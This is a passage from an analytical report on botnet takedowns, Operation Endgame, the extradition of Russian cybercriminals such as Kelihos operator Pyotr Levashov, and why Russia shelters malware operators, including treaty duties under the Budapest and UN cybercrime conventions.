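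The indictment also dates the Qakbot infection for each of the first six victims, and the payment followed 3 to 36 days later. Cleaning a computer therefore prevents a ransom only if it happens quickly, and the 2023 uninstaller probably helped mostly people with recent infections. The indictment mentions no Qakbot infection for the two victims of 2025, which fits the allegation that the gang had changed its methods, but it doesn't specify how anyone got into those two companies.

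Prosecutors chose these payments to support a charge, not to record all of Gallyamov's income. The first conspiracy charge requires proof of only one act that furthered the plan, and prosecutors pick acts they can prove. The Justice Department estimated in 2023 that, between October 2021 and April 2023, Qakbot's administrators received fees from ransoms totalling about $58 million. The six listed payments from that period come to about $2 million. In the 2021 case described earlier, nearly half of the ransom went to a Qakbot administrator's address. If that share was at all typical, the list leaves out most of the fees.

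For the same reason, it can't show whether the takedown hurt him. No payment appears between March 2023 and January 2025. He may have earned little in those 22 months, or prosecutors may have lacked good evidence or not needed more examples. The two payments from January 2025 may be on the list because the FBI could trace them. They total about as much bitcoin as the FBI seized that April, though neither the indictment nor the announcement links the payments to the seizure.

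### The rounds of Operation Endgame

In 2021 police took down a botnet called Emotet, but the takedown did not last. Investigators kept looking for Emotet's operators, and Eurojust reported that the operators had gone on to create other botnets. In response, the first round of Operation Endgame targeted those botnets in May 2024.

Police searched 16 places that week and arrested four people. They also added eight fugitives to Europe's Most Wanted list, according to DW's *Europol hits malware network in major cybercrime operation*. In later actions, police took offline several cryptocurrency exchanges that had handled criminal money, and detained or questioned five people over the use of SmokeLoader, the pay-per-install service.

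The second round, in May 2025, partly targeted groups that had replaced the ones police hit in 2024. Police identified suspects but did not arrest them. German authorities put 18 suspects on the Most Wanted list, according to Eurojust.

In November 2025, police acted against Rhadamanthys, another password stealer, a remote-control program called VenomRAT, and a botnet called Elysium. They arrested the main suspect behind VenomRAT in Greece. The main suspect behind Rhadamanthys had access to more than 100,000 of the victims' cryptocurrency wallets. According to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025), the thieves had not yet used the stolen login data to empty them. The seizure may have prevented large losses if the suspect had no other copy of the login data and the owners moved their money in time.

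The fourth round, in June 2026, targeted StealC, Amadey and SocGholish, a loader that police link to Evil Corp. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) mentions no arrests. The fifth, in November 2026, hit Gootloader, StealC and a remote-control program called CastleRAT, again without arrests. Police also announced no charges and seized no cryptocurrency, according to *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026).

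| Round | Servers | Domains | Arrests announced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | over 100 | over 2,000 | 4 | Eurojust |
| May 2025 | over 300 | 650 | none | Eurojust |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | 1 | Eurojust |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | none | Eurojust |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | none | Operation Endgame |

Together the five rounds hit nearly 2,000 servers and about 3,000 domains, and led to five arrests. Police put 26 people on the Most Wanted list in the first two rounds, or fewer if anyone appeared in both.

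These totals measure police activity better than they measure the effect on criminals, who can rent new servers. Some malware came back. Bumblebee and Trickbot were targets in both 2024 and 2025, and DanaBot, a target in May 2025, had resurfaced by November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. But IcedID, Pikabot and SmokeLoader, which police targeted in the first round, were not on Eurojust's list for the second. They may have stayed down, or police may have had other priorities. Counting only the malware that reappears in later rounds underestimates how often takedowns work.

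Reports also conflict on how much data was stolen. Otto reported that the November 2026 round had exposed the credentials of 6.4 million victims. Martin reported 6.4 million credentials from more than 40,000 victims, or about 160 each. That average is plausible because a password stealer copies every login saved on a computer. The servers that police seized in June held more than 24 million logins from 384,000 computers, according to Politie's *Operation Endgame*.

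### StealC comes back

StealC shows how the police response has changed. After the June takedown, the Dutch police kept watching for new StealC servers and took them down as they appeared, rather than waiting for the next big operation. By November 12, police had removed 102 servers, including 80 taken down by the Dutch, according to Politie.

Other accounts imply that police took down all 102 servers in a single week of November. Martin, for example, wrote that European police had dismantled more than 100 StealC servers that week. The Dutch account is probably more reliable here, since the Dutch police did most of the work. If it is right, the November total of 235 servers includes many that police had removed over the previous five months.

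A hundred servers in one week would mean that the operators had rebuilt a large network undisturbed, whereas a hundred over five months means that they kept losing servers as they rebuilt, which should have delayed them and driven away customers. In that case, the police made StealC less reliable but never stopped it.

Rebuilding also creates evidence. German investigators traced the new StealC network to Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider that the FBI had seized in October 2026 with help from police in Frankfurt and the Netherlands. Carsten Meywirth, head of the cybercrime department at the BKA, argued that anyone who rebuilds after a police action leaves new leads. He is probably right, because a new network requires more rentals and payments and creates more chances to make a mistake. If the suspect is somewhere police can't reach him, these leads won't produce an arrest, but they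 do help police find the next set of servers.

That may be why police keep investigating individuals even when they announce only seizures. During the November round, the Dutch police also investigated the main suspect behind Gootloader. They did not name him or say where he was.

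## Arresting and extraditing operators

Jailing a botnet's operator prevents him from renting new servers to replace the ones police seize, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. His arrest may also deter other criminals, and it gives investigators evidence that servers rarely hold, such as the contents of his devices, his passwords and his account of who else was involved. When he lives abroad, all of this depends on another country being willing to arrest him and hand him over.

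### From a charge to a trial

US investigators often begin with a criminal complaint, a sworn statement that lets a judge issue an arrest warrant. Prosecutors can get an indictment later from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears their evidence in private. A Connecticut court issued a warrant for Pyotr Levashov, who ran the Kelihos spam botnet, on March 24, 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted with Multiple Offenses in Connection with Kelihos Botnet*. Spanish police arrested him two weeks later, and a grand jury indicted him on April 20, while he was in custody.

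Prosecutors also have to tell other countries whom they want. Interpol, through which national police forces share information, can send its members a red notice, a request to find someone and hold him for extradition. Each country decides what legal force to give a red notice, which isn't an international arrest warrant. If prosecutors know where a suspect is going, they can instead ask that country directly to arrest him provisionally. Fewer officials then learn of the plan, which matters because Russia is also a member of Interpol. After a provisional arrest, the requesting country has a limited time, often 60 days or less, to send its full case.

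A judge in the arresting country then decides whether the law and the treaty allow extradition, but not whether the suspect is guilty. Most treaties require dual criminality, which means the act must be a crime in both countries, though not necessarily under the same name, and usually one that carries at least a year in prison. In 2000 the Philippines had no law against spreading malware, so its prosecutors dropped their case against the man suspected of releasing the ILOVEYOU worm, and the United States couldn't have him extradited either. Such gaps are rarer now. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, commits its members to outlawing the same basic offences, such as breaking into computers and damaging data. Its members include Spain, Italy, Cyprus and Georgia, but not Russia.

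Many treaties also exclude political offences, and a court can refuse to send someone to a country where he would face torture. According to CyberScoop's *Pioneering spammer Peter Levashov is sentenced to time served after 33 months*, Levashov told the Russian news agency RIA that the Americans wanted information about the Russian military and the ruling party, and that they would torture him and he would be dead within a year. Spain extradited him anyway, and he was out on bail less than two years later.

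Under the rule of specialty, a country can try an extradited suspect only for the offences that the extradition covered, unless the country that handed them over agrees to more. Prosecutors who think that someone ran several botnets therefore have a good reason to include all of them in the original request.

The suspect's own country may also request his extradition. A government that receives two requests usually weighs how serious the alleged crimes are, where they took place, the suspect's nationality and which request came first. Russia has a reason to make a rival request even when it has little interest in a trial, because a successful one brings its citizen home. Putting him on a wanted list also gives a sympathetic court a legal ground for sending him back. After Thai police arrested a Russian programmer named Denis Obrezko in November 2025, Russian diplomats visited him and sought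 his return, and Moscow put him on an international wanted list, as Antoniuk reports in *Hacker linked to Void Blizzard faces charges over cyberespionage campaign*. Russia may have wanted to prosecute him, but Thailand handed him to the United States.

Extraditing and prosecuting operators is slow. Spain held Levashov for ten months before it extradited him in February 2018. He pleaded guilty that September, but the judge did not sentence him until July 2021.

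### Waiting for suspects to travel

Russia doesn't extradite its own citizens, so US prosecutors usually have to wait until a Russian suspect travels abroad. Spanish police arrested Levashov while he was in Barcelona with his family. Czech police arrested Yevgeny Nikulin, who had hacked LinkedIn, as he entered the country in October 2016. Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, a businessman who traded shares using hacked press releases, in March 2021.

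Such arrests happened regularly until 2021 and have been less common since, according to RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*. Suspects may have learned from earlier arrests to stay at home. The decline may also be due to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which made it harder for Russians to visit Europe and weakened cooperation between police forces.

In the summer of 2026, the United States extradited three Russians from Thailand, Cyprus and Georgia, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). All three cases involve hacking or online fraud, but only one resembles a botnet case.

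Obrezko landed in Thailand on October 31, 2025. Police arrested him in Phuket six days later, and Thailand extradited him to the United States in June. US prosecutors say he supplied a server and a domain to Void Blizzard, a group that spied on companies and government agencies for the Russian state. An FBI affidavit says he worked for the FSB, Russia's main security service, from 2012 to 2017. He was still charged only by complaint when he arrived. A grand jury indicted him in July for conspiring to commit computer fraud and abuse, and he pleaded not guilty, according to GDN Online's *Russian man refutes US cyber spying accusation*.

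Bart van den Berg, who had worked on the Dutch government's response to the group, suggested to RFE/RL that by going to Thailand, Obrezko had either underestimated Western intelligence or overestimated how well Russia would protect him.

Cyprus extradited Searzhudin Aktulaev on August 28, more than 15 months after his arrest. His case is the closest to a botnet. Prosecutors allege that he and his partners used about 255 fake accounts on a website for freelance workers to send infected Excel files to some 80,000 users. The files installed programs that gave the gang remote control of the computers, and thousands of infected machines contacted a single command-and-control domain, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Man Extradited Over Malware Campaign Targeting Freelancers*. Prosecutors date the campaign to 2016 and 2017, so although his arrest eight years later may bring him to justice,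 it came too late to protect those victims.

Georgia extradited Sergei Filimonov to the United States, and he appeared in court in Atlanta on September 4. His alleged gang bought search-engine advertisements that led bank customers to fake login pages, then used their passwords to transfer money out of their accounts. The FBI had confirmed losses of about $14.6 million by December 2025 (Warminsky, 2026, *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US*). The scheme didn't need a botnet because customers entered their passwords on the fake pages themselves.

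In November 2026 Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh, to the United States. Prosecutors say he belonged to a crew affiliated with two ransomware operations, INC and Lynx, which stole data from American hospitals and schools and threatened to publish it. The FBI puts the crew's ransom demands at more than $500 million (Markovic, 2026, *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands*).

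These four extraditions show that travelling is still risky for a suspect. They are much weaker evidence about whether arresting an operator stops his botnet, because none of the four, unlike Levashov, is accused of running a botnet that was active when police caught him.

### Kelihos: arrest and seizure within two days

Levashov rented out his botnets and charged by the number of emails sent. On Waledac, which he ran before Kelihos, a million advertisements cost $200. A million fake job offers to recruit money mules cost $300, and a million messages designed to steal passwords cost $500, according to Krebs on Security (2021).

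US prosecutors first charged Levashov in 2008, as a partner of the American spammer Alan Ralsky. Ralsky went to prison, but nobody caught Levashov, according to SecurityWeek's *U.S. Authorities Take Down Kelihos Botnet as Alleged Creator is Arrested*.

For the next few years defenders went after his botnets without having him in custody. Researchers took over Waledac in September 2010, and the first version of Kelihos appeared that December. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017) describes attempts to take down Kelihos in 2011, 2012 and 2013. According to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*, every takeover led to a sturdier new version. The fifth version had been running since the summer of 2013.

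That version was a peer-to-peer botnet, like Sality, and had a similar weakness. Some machines relayed orders from a few "job servers" that Levashov controlled, and the rest sent the spam. He had digitally signed the list of job servers, so nobody without his key could substitute their own. But the lists of ordinary peers, which could hold up to 3,000 entries each, were unsigned.

Spanish police arrested Levashov on April 7, 2017. The next day investigators began filling the peer lists with false entries, until the infected machines could reach only a sinkhole. If none of its peers answered, a machine could use Kelihos's backup domains to rejoin the network, so investigators redirected those to the sinkhole too. Court orders from Alaska let them do this, record the victims' internet addresses so that someone could warn them, and block commands from an operator trying to regain control, according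 to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet*.

If Levashov had not been in custody, he might have been able to fight the takeover. The malware could accept a second signed list, of trusted relays, which CrowdStrike thought he had designed for recovering machines after a takeover. CrowdStrike never saw that list in use, and someone else may have had the signing key.

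The timing of the arrest and the seizure probably mattered. If investigators had seized the botnet first, Levashov would have had a reason to fly home early. If they had arrested him and waited a few weeks to seize it, a partner might have moved the operation out of their reach.

The sinkhole also gave a fairly good count of the botnet. In the first five days, it received requests for new peers from nearly 120,000 internet addresses, but the ID numbers the malware gave each machine showed that only about 46,000 computers were behind them. Addresses change often, so counting them would have made Kelihos look more than twice as large. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* reports 50,541 infections, close to the Justice Department's figure of at least 50,000.

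### Incapacitation

Kelihos is good evidence for incapacitation because its operator faced takedowns both with and without being arrested. He remained free after the takeover of Waledac and the three attempts against Kelihos, and each time he had a working botnet again. After his arrest in 2017, no sixth version of Kelihos appeared, and in late 2018 CrowdStrike was calling the fifth version the last.

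In 2017, investigators also took over the whole peer-to-peer network, the servers behind it and the backup domains. The earlier operations may have been less thorough, but I doubt that explains most of the difference in outcome.

After losing Waledac, Levashov built a new botnet in three months without needing the old machines, and he could presumably have done so again.

Kelihos also depended heavily on one person. An arrest should do less damage to a business like Conti, whose managers could hire a replacement, or to KimWolf, if a team ran it. Levashov's arrest also didn't stop his customers. In 2017 Kelihos was spreading Trickbot, among other malware, and Trickbot's operators carried on for years without Kelihos.

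Arresting an operator restrains him only while he is in custody or under supervision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Who Operated Kelihos Botnet Pleads Guilty* reports that Levashov pleaded guilty to four crimes, including wire fraud and intentional damage to a protected computer. The court released him on bail in January 2020, 33 months after his arrest. Cimpanu's *Kelihos botnet creator sentenced to time served* reports that in 2021 Judge Robert Chatigny sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served and three years of supervised release, during which his computer would be monitored.

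Federal guidelines had suggested 121 to 151 months. Chatigny thought that they overstated how serious the crimes were and that Levashov was unlikely to offend again. The plea agreement put the harm at about $7 million, but that figure mixed victims' losses with Levashov's gains, and prosecutors admitted that an accurate total was difficult to reach.

### Evidence and cooperation

Police can copy a botnet's databases without arresting anyone, so the clearest benefit an arrest adds is access to the suspect's own devices. Thai police took a laptop, a phone and a digital wallet from Obrezko's hotel room. Such devices may hold private chats, the names of partners and the keys to cryptocurrency. But the FBI had already traced him through email accounts and cryptocurrency payments, because it needed that evidence to get a warrant. What the devices added may become clear only at a trial.

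A suspect in custody can also trade information for a shorter sentence. The evidence that Levashov did so is mixed. The court postponed his sentencing repeatedly for almost two years and then released him, which is consistent with such a trade. But US prosecutors normally ask the judge for leniency when a defendant has given valuable help, and they asked for 12 to 14.5 years in his case. The judge's stated reasons for the sentence were also unrelated to cooperation.

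US authorities caught one of Levashov's suppliers. Oleg Koshkin, a Russian who had lived in Estonia, ran a "crypting" service that hid Kelihos from antivirus software, and a jury convicted him in June 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Convicted of Charges Relating to Kelihos Botnet*. Police had arrested him in California in 2019, two years after Levashov's arrest. The first arrest may have led investigators to Koshkin, but they could also have found him through the websites where he advertised.

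Arrests very likely produce useful evidence, but outsiders can seldom measure how much. Police have good reasons to keep an informer's help secret, so the public record probably understates this benefit.

### Deterrence

The evidence for deterrence is the weakest of the three. Levashov is a counterexample, since he launched Kelihos about two years after prosecutors charged him, and after his American partner had been convicted. He may have thought the conviction in Michigan had little to do with him as long as he was in Russia.

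His own sentence probably didn't deter many people either. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Krebs on Security that sentences like this one tend to weaken deterrence, but he doubted that hackers in St. Petersburg were following the case and taking it as permission to continue. Research on other kinds of crime generally finds that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and that chance is small for an operator who never leaves Russia.

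Arrests abroad may do more to deter botnet operators from travelling than from committing crimes. An operator who gives up holidays in Spain can still run his botnet from home. To find out whether arrests reduce crime, researchers would have to compare criminals' activity before and after the arrests, and separate their effect from that of the seizures that often accompany them.

### How extradition fails

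Courts sometimes refuse extradition requests. In 2018 the High Court in London blocked the extradition of Lauri Love, a British man whom US prosecutors had accused of hacking government agencies, partly because of the risk to his health. Britain could still have tried him itself, so such a refusal differs from the protection a safe-harbor state provides. If a court in a third country refuses to extradite a Russian suspect, he can return to Russia, now aware that he is wanted.

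Even a successful extradition may remove the wrong person. Levashov lost a major customer when Ralsky was imprisoned, but he went on to build a larger business. Koshkin, who helped hide Levashov's botnet, received four years in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Who Helped Kelihos Malware Evade Detection Sentenced to 4 Years*. That was 15 months more than Levashov received, probably in part because Levashov pleaded guilty and Koshkin went to trial. But an operator can replace a crypter like Koshkin, and a count of arrests gives both men equal weight. Police had a similar problem with GozNym, whose developer stayed free.

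Governments can also cut a sentence short by exchanging prisoners. A US court sentenced Klyushin to nine years, but he returned to Russia in 2024 in a swap that freed Americans from Russian prisons. He had been in custody for a little over three years since his arrest, which is still longer than Levashov was. Measured against the sentencing guidelines for Levashov, the judge's leniency spared him more prison time than the swap spared Klyushin.

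Levashov left prison under court supervision, while Klyushin returned to Russia, which won't extradite him and where US officials can't supervise him. Prisoner exchanges may also weaken deterrence for people with connections to the Russian state, who can hope to be traded home, and they give Russia a reason to hold foreigners it can trade. An ordinary botnet operator can't count on an exchange, because Moscow would have to value him enough to give up a prisoner for him.

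Most foreign convicts eventually go home. A court sentenced Nikulin to seven years in prison in 2020, and the United States deported him to Russia in 2023. By then he had spent far longer in custody than Levashov or Klyushin.

### How many suspects are ever caught?

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of indicted hackers who are eventually caught, but the FBI publishes a count of handovers. According to Markovic, FBI director Kash Patel said in November 2026 that the bureau had recorded 157 extraditions over 21 months, up 121%, and 84 other transfers of custody from abroad, up 71%. If the comparison is with an earlier period of the same length, extraditions rose from about 71 to 157.

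These numbers appear to cover suspects of every kind, not only hackers. They also don't include how many people the FBI was looking for. Extraditions could double while the share of suspects caught fell, if prosecutors charged more than twice as many people.

Lists of fugitives, such as the one from Operation Endgame's second round, make the capture rate look too low. Police publicise the suspects they have failed to arrest, so the lists leave out anyone they caught quietly, for example at an airport.

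Calculating a proper arrest rate would require following everyone charged in a given year for a long time. Sealed charges make this difficult because outsiders can't count suspects whose names are still secret. The length of follow-up matters just as much. In 2016, Levashov would have counted as having escaped US prosecutors for eight years, but a year later he was in a Spanish jail.

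## Why some states shelter operators

Article 61 of the Russian constitution bars the state from deporting or extraditing its own citizens, with no exception for serious crimes or strong evidence. The Russian government could not lawfully send Rustam Gallyamov, Qakbot's alleged leader, to Los Angeles even if it wanted to.

Many countries restrict the extradition of their own citizens. Brazil doesn't extradite its native-born citizens, and Germany extradites Germans only to other EU countries and international courts. But these countries can prosecute their citizens at home for crimes against foreigners. Georgia prosecuted the leader of the GozNym gang, a Georgian, and a court in Tbilisi sentenced him to seven years in prison in 2019, while the gang's developer stayed free in Russia.

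Russia has the laws it needs to prosecute botnet operators. Its criminal code outlaws creating and spreading malware, and someone who runs a botnet from Moscow commits at least part of the crime on Russian soil. Russia is a safe harbor because it fails to prosecute, and the reasons seem to be mostly political. The FSB has no formal power to investigate crimes in foreign territory, according to The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy*, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the FSB arrested members of REvil, a ransomware group that attacked foreign companies, in January 2022.

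### The duty to extradite or prosecute

Some treaties require a state that won't extradite a suspect to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Lawyers call this the duty to extradite or prosecute. For most crimes, a state has the duty only if it has joined such a treaty.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia helped prepare the convention but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports.

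Russia says it objects to the convention because Article 32 threatens its sovereignty. The article lets investigators in some cases obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, for example if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees. Alexander Seger, who used to run the convention's secretariat, writes in Just Security that G8 ministers agreed on the provision at a 1999 meeting in Moscow. He thinks Russia stayed out because it wanted more state control over information and had little interest in effective cooperation. Seger is defending a treaty he once administered, but the Moscow meeting makes Russia's objection less convincing.

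Russia then promoted its own treaty at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Thirteen more, including India and the Netherlands, signed over four days in September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on December 4, 2026, not including the United States. The convention is open for signature only until the end of 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office.

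A signature alone doesn't bind a state to the convention's duties. Forty states have to ratify the convention before it takes effect, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have done so. Russia has signed but not ratified it. In August, Meduza reported that the Russian government would submit the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations it had not yet made public.

If a state refuses extradition only because the suspect is its citizen, the UN Cybercrime Convention requires it, on request, to "submit the case without undue delay" to its own authorities, according to the text published by the Cyber Policy Portal. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that if Russia ratifies, continuing to shelter cybercriminals could breach its obligations, and another member could take it to the International Court of Justice. The other member would first have to try negotiation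 and then request arbitration. If the two states still couldn't agree on how to organise it after six months, either could go to the court.

This route would probably achieve little. A state can opt out of the court's jurisdiction when it ratifies, and all three that have ratified did so, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States could not use the convention against Russia without joining it. The duty is also fairly weak, since it only obliges a government to send a case to prosecutors, who may then decide that the evidence is too thin or charge the suspect with something minor.

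Russia and the United States both belong to an older UN treaty, the Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which already contains almost the same duty for serious crimes by organised groups that work across borders. Many botnet gangs seem to fit that description. Russia never opted out of that treaty's court clause, as Just Security points out, but the United States did and so can't sue Russia under it. Russia has had this duty for about two decades and has remained a safe harbor throughout. Seger therefore seems right to expect that the new convention will have little effect on Russian cybercrime, though he hopes its review process might at least expose what Russia does.

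Russia is still trying to change the convention. A Foreign Ministry official said that talks on an additional protocol would begin in Vienna in January 2027, according to РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). Seger expects Russia to propose again offences that other countries rejected, such as "extremism" and incitement to subversive activities. These offences would be more useful for prosecuting dissidents than botnet operators.

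### When a state is responsible for criminals on its territory

A state might also have a duty to stop such criminals even if it hasn't joined any cybercrime treaty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, without needing to find that Albania had laid them.

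Governments disagree about whether this principle creates a binding duty for computer crime. In 2015 UN experts from 20 countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts with computers, but they called this a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands consider the duty binding. Britain, Israel and the United States doubt that it is, even though the United States accuses Russia of sheltering criminals.

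Governments have good reason to be cautious about a binding duty, because it would apply to them too. KimWolf's command-and-control server, for example, was on a machine rented from an American company. Supporters usually answer that the duty applies only when a state knows about the harm, and requires only reasonable steps against it. A country that shuts down a malicious server after a warning would therefore meet the duty, but one that ignores repeated warnings about a named operator would not.

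The law is clearer when officials direct the criminals. If a state instructs a hacker to break into a computer, or controls the operation, it is responsible for the attack as though its own staff had carried it out. A state that merely tolerates the hacker isn't responsible in this way. A victim's legal case therefore depends on how closely the state was involved, which is usually what outsiders know least about.

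### From inability to direct orders

*Dark Covenant* (2021), a report by the security company Recorded Future, divides the connections between the Russian state and cybercriminals into direct, indirect and tacit. In 2012, Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, had proposed a finer scale of ten steps, from a state that forbids attacks and helps stop them to one that combines criminals with its own forces. Five kinds of relationship are enough to show how much the quality of the evidence varies.

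Some states are unable to prosecute, as the Philippines was in the ILOVEYOU case because it had no law against hacking. The evidence for this is strong, since prosecutors publicly dropped the case. The country passed such a law within weeks of the worm's release and later joined the Budapest Convention.

Toleration is harder to prove because it consists of officials doing nothing. The best evidence comes from the malware. REvil's ransomware spared computers it identified as being in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet states. Anyone with a copy can confirm this, but it shows only that the criminals expected trouble if they attacked locals. They could have learned to expect it from past arrests, without an agreement with anyone.

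Criminals don't always follow such rules, either. According to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), ransomware operators have also forbidden attacks on the BRICS countries, which include Russia, China and India. Yet the report also lists India as Asia's most targeted country in 2024, with 100 victims listed on extortion sites. The groups that attacked Indian companies may have had no such rule or ignored it.

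Bribed officials can protect criminals even when the state has no policy of sheltering them. In January 2025 the Russian government seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former member of the Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes. Recorded Future describes the seizure as part of a bribery case tied to leaders of Infraud, a forum for trading stolen card data. Because Russia brought the case against one of its own investigators, the evidence doesn't depend on Western accusations. The prosecution also suggests that the state hadn't approved this protection.

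The fourth kind is protection by well-connected people. For instance, the US Treasury says the former FSB officer Eduard Benderskiy kept Russian authorities from pursuing Evil Corp (RFE/RL, *U.S., British Authorities Publicly Link Ex-FSB Officer To Notorious Russian Ransomware Group*).

The evidence about Conti and Trickbot is weaker. In leaked chats from another ransomware group, a Qakbot developer called "Chuck" claimed that "Bentley", the leader of Trickbot, had links to the FSB. Recorded Future takes "Bentley" to be Vitaly Kovalev, but Maksim Galochkin may also have used the alias, so it isn't entirely clear whom "Chuck" meant. "Chuck" may also have been repeating a rumour. Recorded Future cites an unnamed researcher's allegation that a member of parliament flew to Dubai with Conti members, and concludes that the politician was probably protecting them. Even if they did fly together,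 that is poor evidence that he protected them.

Direct tasking is the closest relationship, and the best example is a 2017 case in which US prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing criminal hackers to break into Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada, pleaded guilty in the United States and received five years in prison. The officers never stood trial in the United States, but Baratov's plea makes the case stronger than an untested accusation.

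Conti's leaked chats also contain signs that Russian intelligence agencies gave the group tasks. A senior member called "Professor" supplied a list for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, to review. He also mentioned contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, who wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future infers that he was either an informant or paying for protection, but the messages don't show which.

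Conti's targets included Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists that has exposed Russian spies, and an American military contractor. Bellingcat is a suspicious target because journalists can rarely pay large ransoms, and Conti reportedly went after it for the FSB. The contractor is weaker evidence that Conti worked for the state, because a gang with hundreds of victims will break into some organisations that interest spies by chance, and can offer the spies the files afterwards.

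Karen Nershi and Shelby Grossman, then at Stanford, looked for state influence in the timing of attacks on several thousand ransomware victims from 2019 to 2022. They found that groups based in Russia increased their attacks before elections in several democracies, while groups based elsewhere did not. They concluded that the Russia-based groups were independent businesses that occasionally did the government favours. Their data covered only a few elections, so the pattern could be a coincidence, but the conclusion fits the chats fairly well.

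Experts disagree about how close states and the operators they shelter usually are. Seger writes that Russian agencies and criminals appear to have merged into one network under the regime's overall direction. But Western officials told The Record that Evil Corp's ties to the state were exceptional. The officials' view fits the public evidence better. Most well-documented cases of a state giving criminals tasks involve a few people, and a botnet operator needs little government direction to steal money.

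Recorded Future's three *Dark Covenant* reports are not three independent confirmations. *Dark Covenant 2.0*, published in 2023, started from the 2021 report and relied heavily on open sources, and the 2025 report built on both. Recorded Future also owns The Record. The company calls the events it describes indicators rather than conclusive proof.

### What happened to REvil

If operators in Russia had complete impunity, Russian courts would never convict them. They sometimes do, and REvil is the best-known case.

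In July 2021 REvil attacked hundreds of companies through software made by Kaseya, an American firm, and demanded $70 million. President Joe Biden told Putin in a phone call that he expected Russia to act against such groups when the United States provided enough information. REvil's websites went offline four days after the call, and American officials said they didn't know why. In January 2022 the FSB announced that it had dismantled the group, using information from the United States.

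Eight of the men were convicted. Four received sentences of four and a half to six years in October 2024. The other four pleaded guilty, and a court released them in June 2025 because they had already served their time in detention.

The four REvil members released in 2025 had served their time, having spent nearly three and a half years in custody. Recorded Future records this correctly in its timeline, but it also cites suspended sentences for REvil members as evidence of Russian leniency. Their time in custody was longer than Pyotr Levashov's 33 months for running Kelihos, so it doesn't show on its own that Russia was unusually lenient.

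Russian prosecutors in the REvil case concentrated on the illegal use of bank card data, and the charges over attacks on foreign companies stalled after the war in Ukraine ended most cooperation with the United States. A US court, by contrast, sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who took part in the Kaseya attack, to 13 years and seven months in prison. Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian whom US prosecutors charged in 2021 over other REvil attacks, was still free in 2025, and the FBI believed he was in Russia.

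Russian courts can be much harsher when the victims are Russian. In 2016 police arrested about 50 suspected members of a gang that used malware called Lurk to steal from Russian banks. In 2022 a court in Yekaterinburg sentenced the gang's members and gave the leader 14 years.

### Later Russian cases

The case of Mikhail Matveev, known as "Wazawaka", is an important test because the Russian charge against him concerns ransomware itself. US prosecutors charged him in 2023 over attacks with several kinds of ransomware, and the US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Matveev had lived openly in Russia and mocked the charges. In late 2024 Russian authorities charged him with creating a program to encrypt companies' files for ransom. He reportedly paid fines, lost some of his cryptocurrency and went home on bail to await trial. As of early December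 2026, there appears to be no public report of a verdict.

His case was one of several after the first round of Operation Endgame in May 2024. Recorded Future lists most of the following actions but warns that Russia may have made other arrests without announcing them.

| Date | Action in Russia | Possible trigger | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Arrest of Fyodor Andreev, an alleged Trickbot member | German police had named him in May | None published |
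| September 2024 | Detention of "Bio", a Conti member | Unknown | Unclear |
| October 2024 | About 100 arrests over Cryptex and UAPS, two money-laundering services | US sanctions and seizures about a week earlier | Leader in pretrial detention in December 2024 |
| November 2024 | Arrest of Matveev | Unknown | No known verdict |
| March 2025 | Arrests over Mamont, a bank-fraud program | Thefts from Russians | None published |
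| April 2025 | Arrest of the head of Aeza, a hosting company | Reported links to an online drug market | None published |

Two of these six actions followed Western pressure on the same people or services, and two concerned harm inside Russia. None is known to have led to a long prison sentence for attacking foreigners.

Recorded Future concludes that Russia has become a "managed market", in which the authorities sacrifice people of little use to them, such as money launderers, and protect those who supply intelligence. The Cryptex case offers some support for this. The Investigative Committee could hardly have identified about 100 suspects in a week, so it had probably been watching the service already and chose to act when American pressure increased. But it may instead have been building an ordinary case and brought the arrests forward because the American seizures would have warned the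 suspects.

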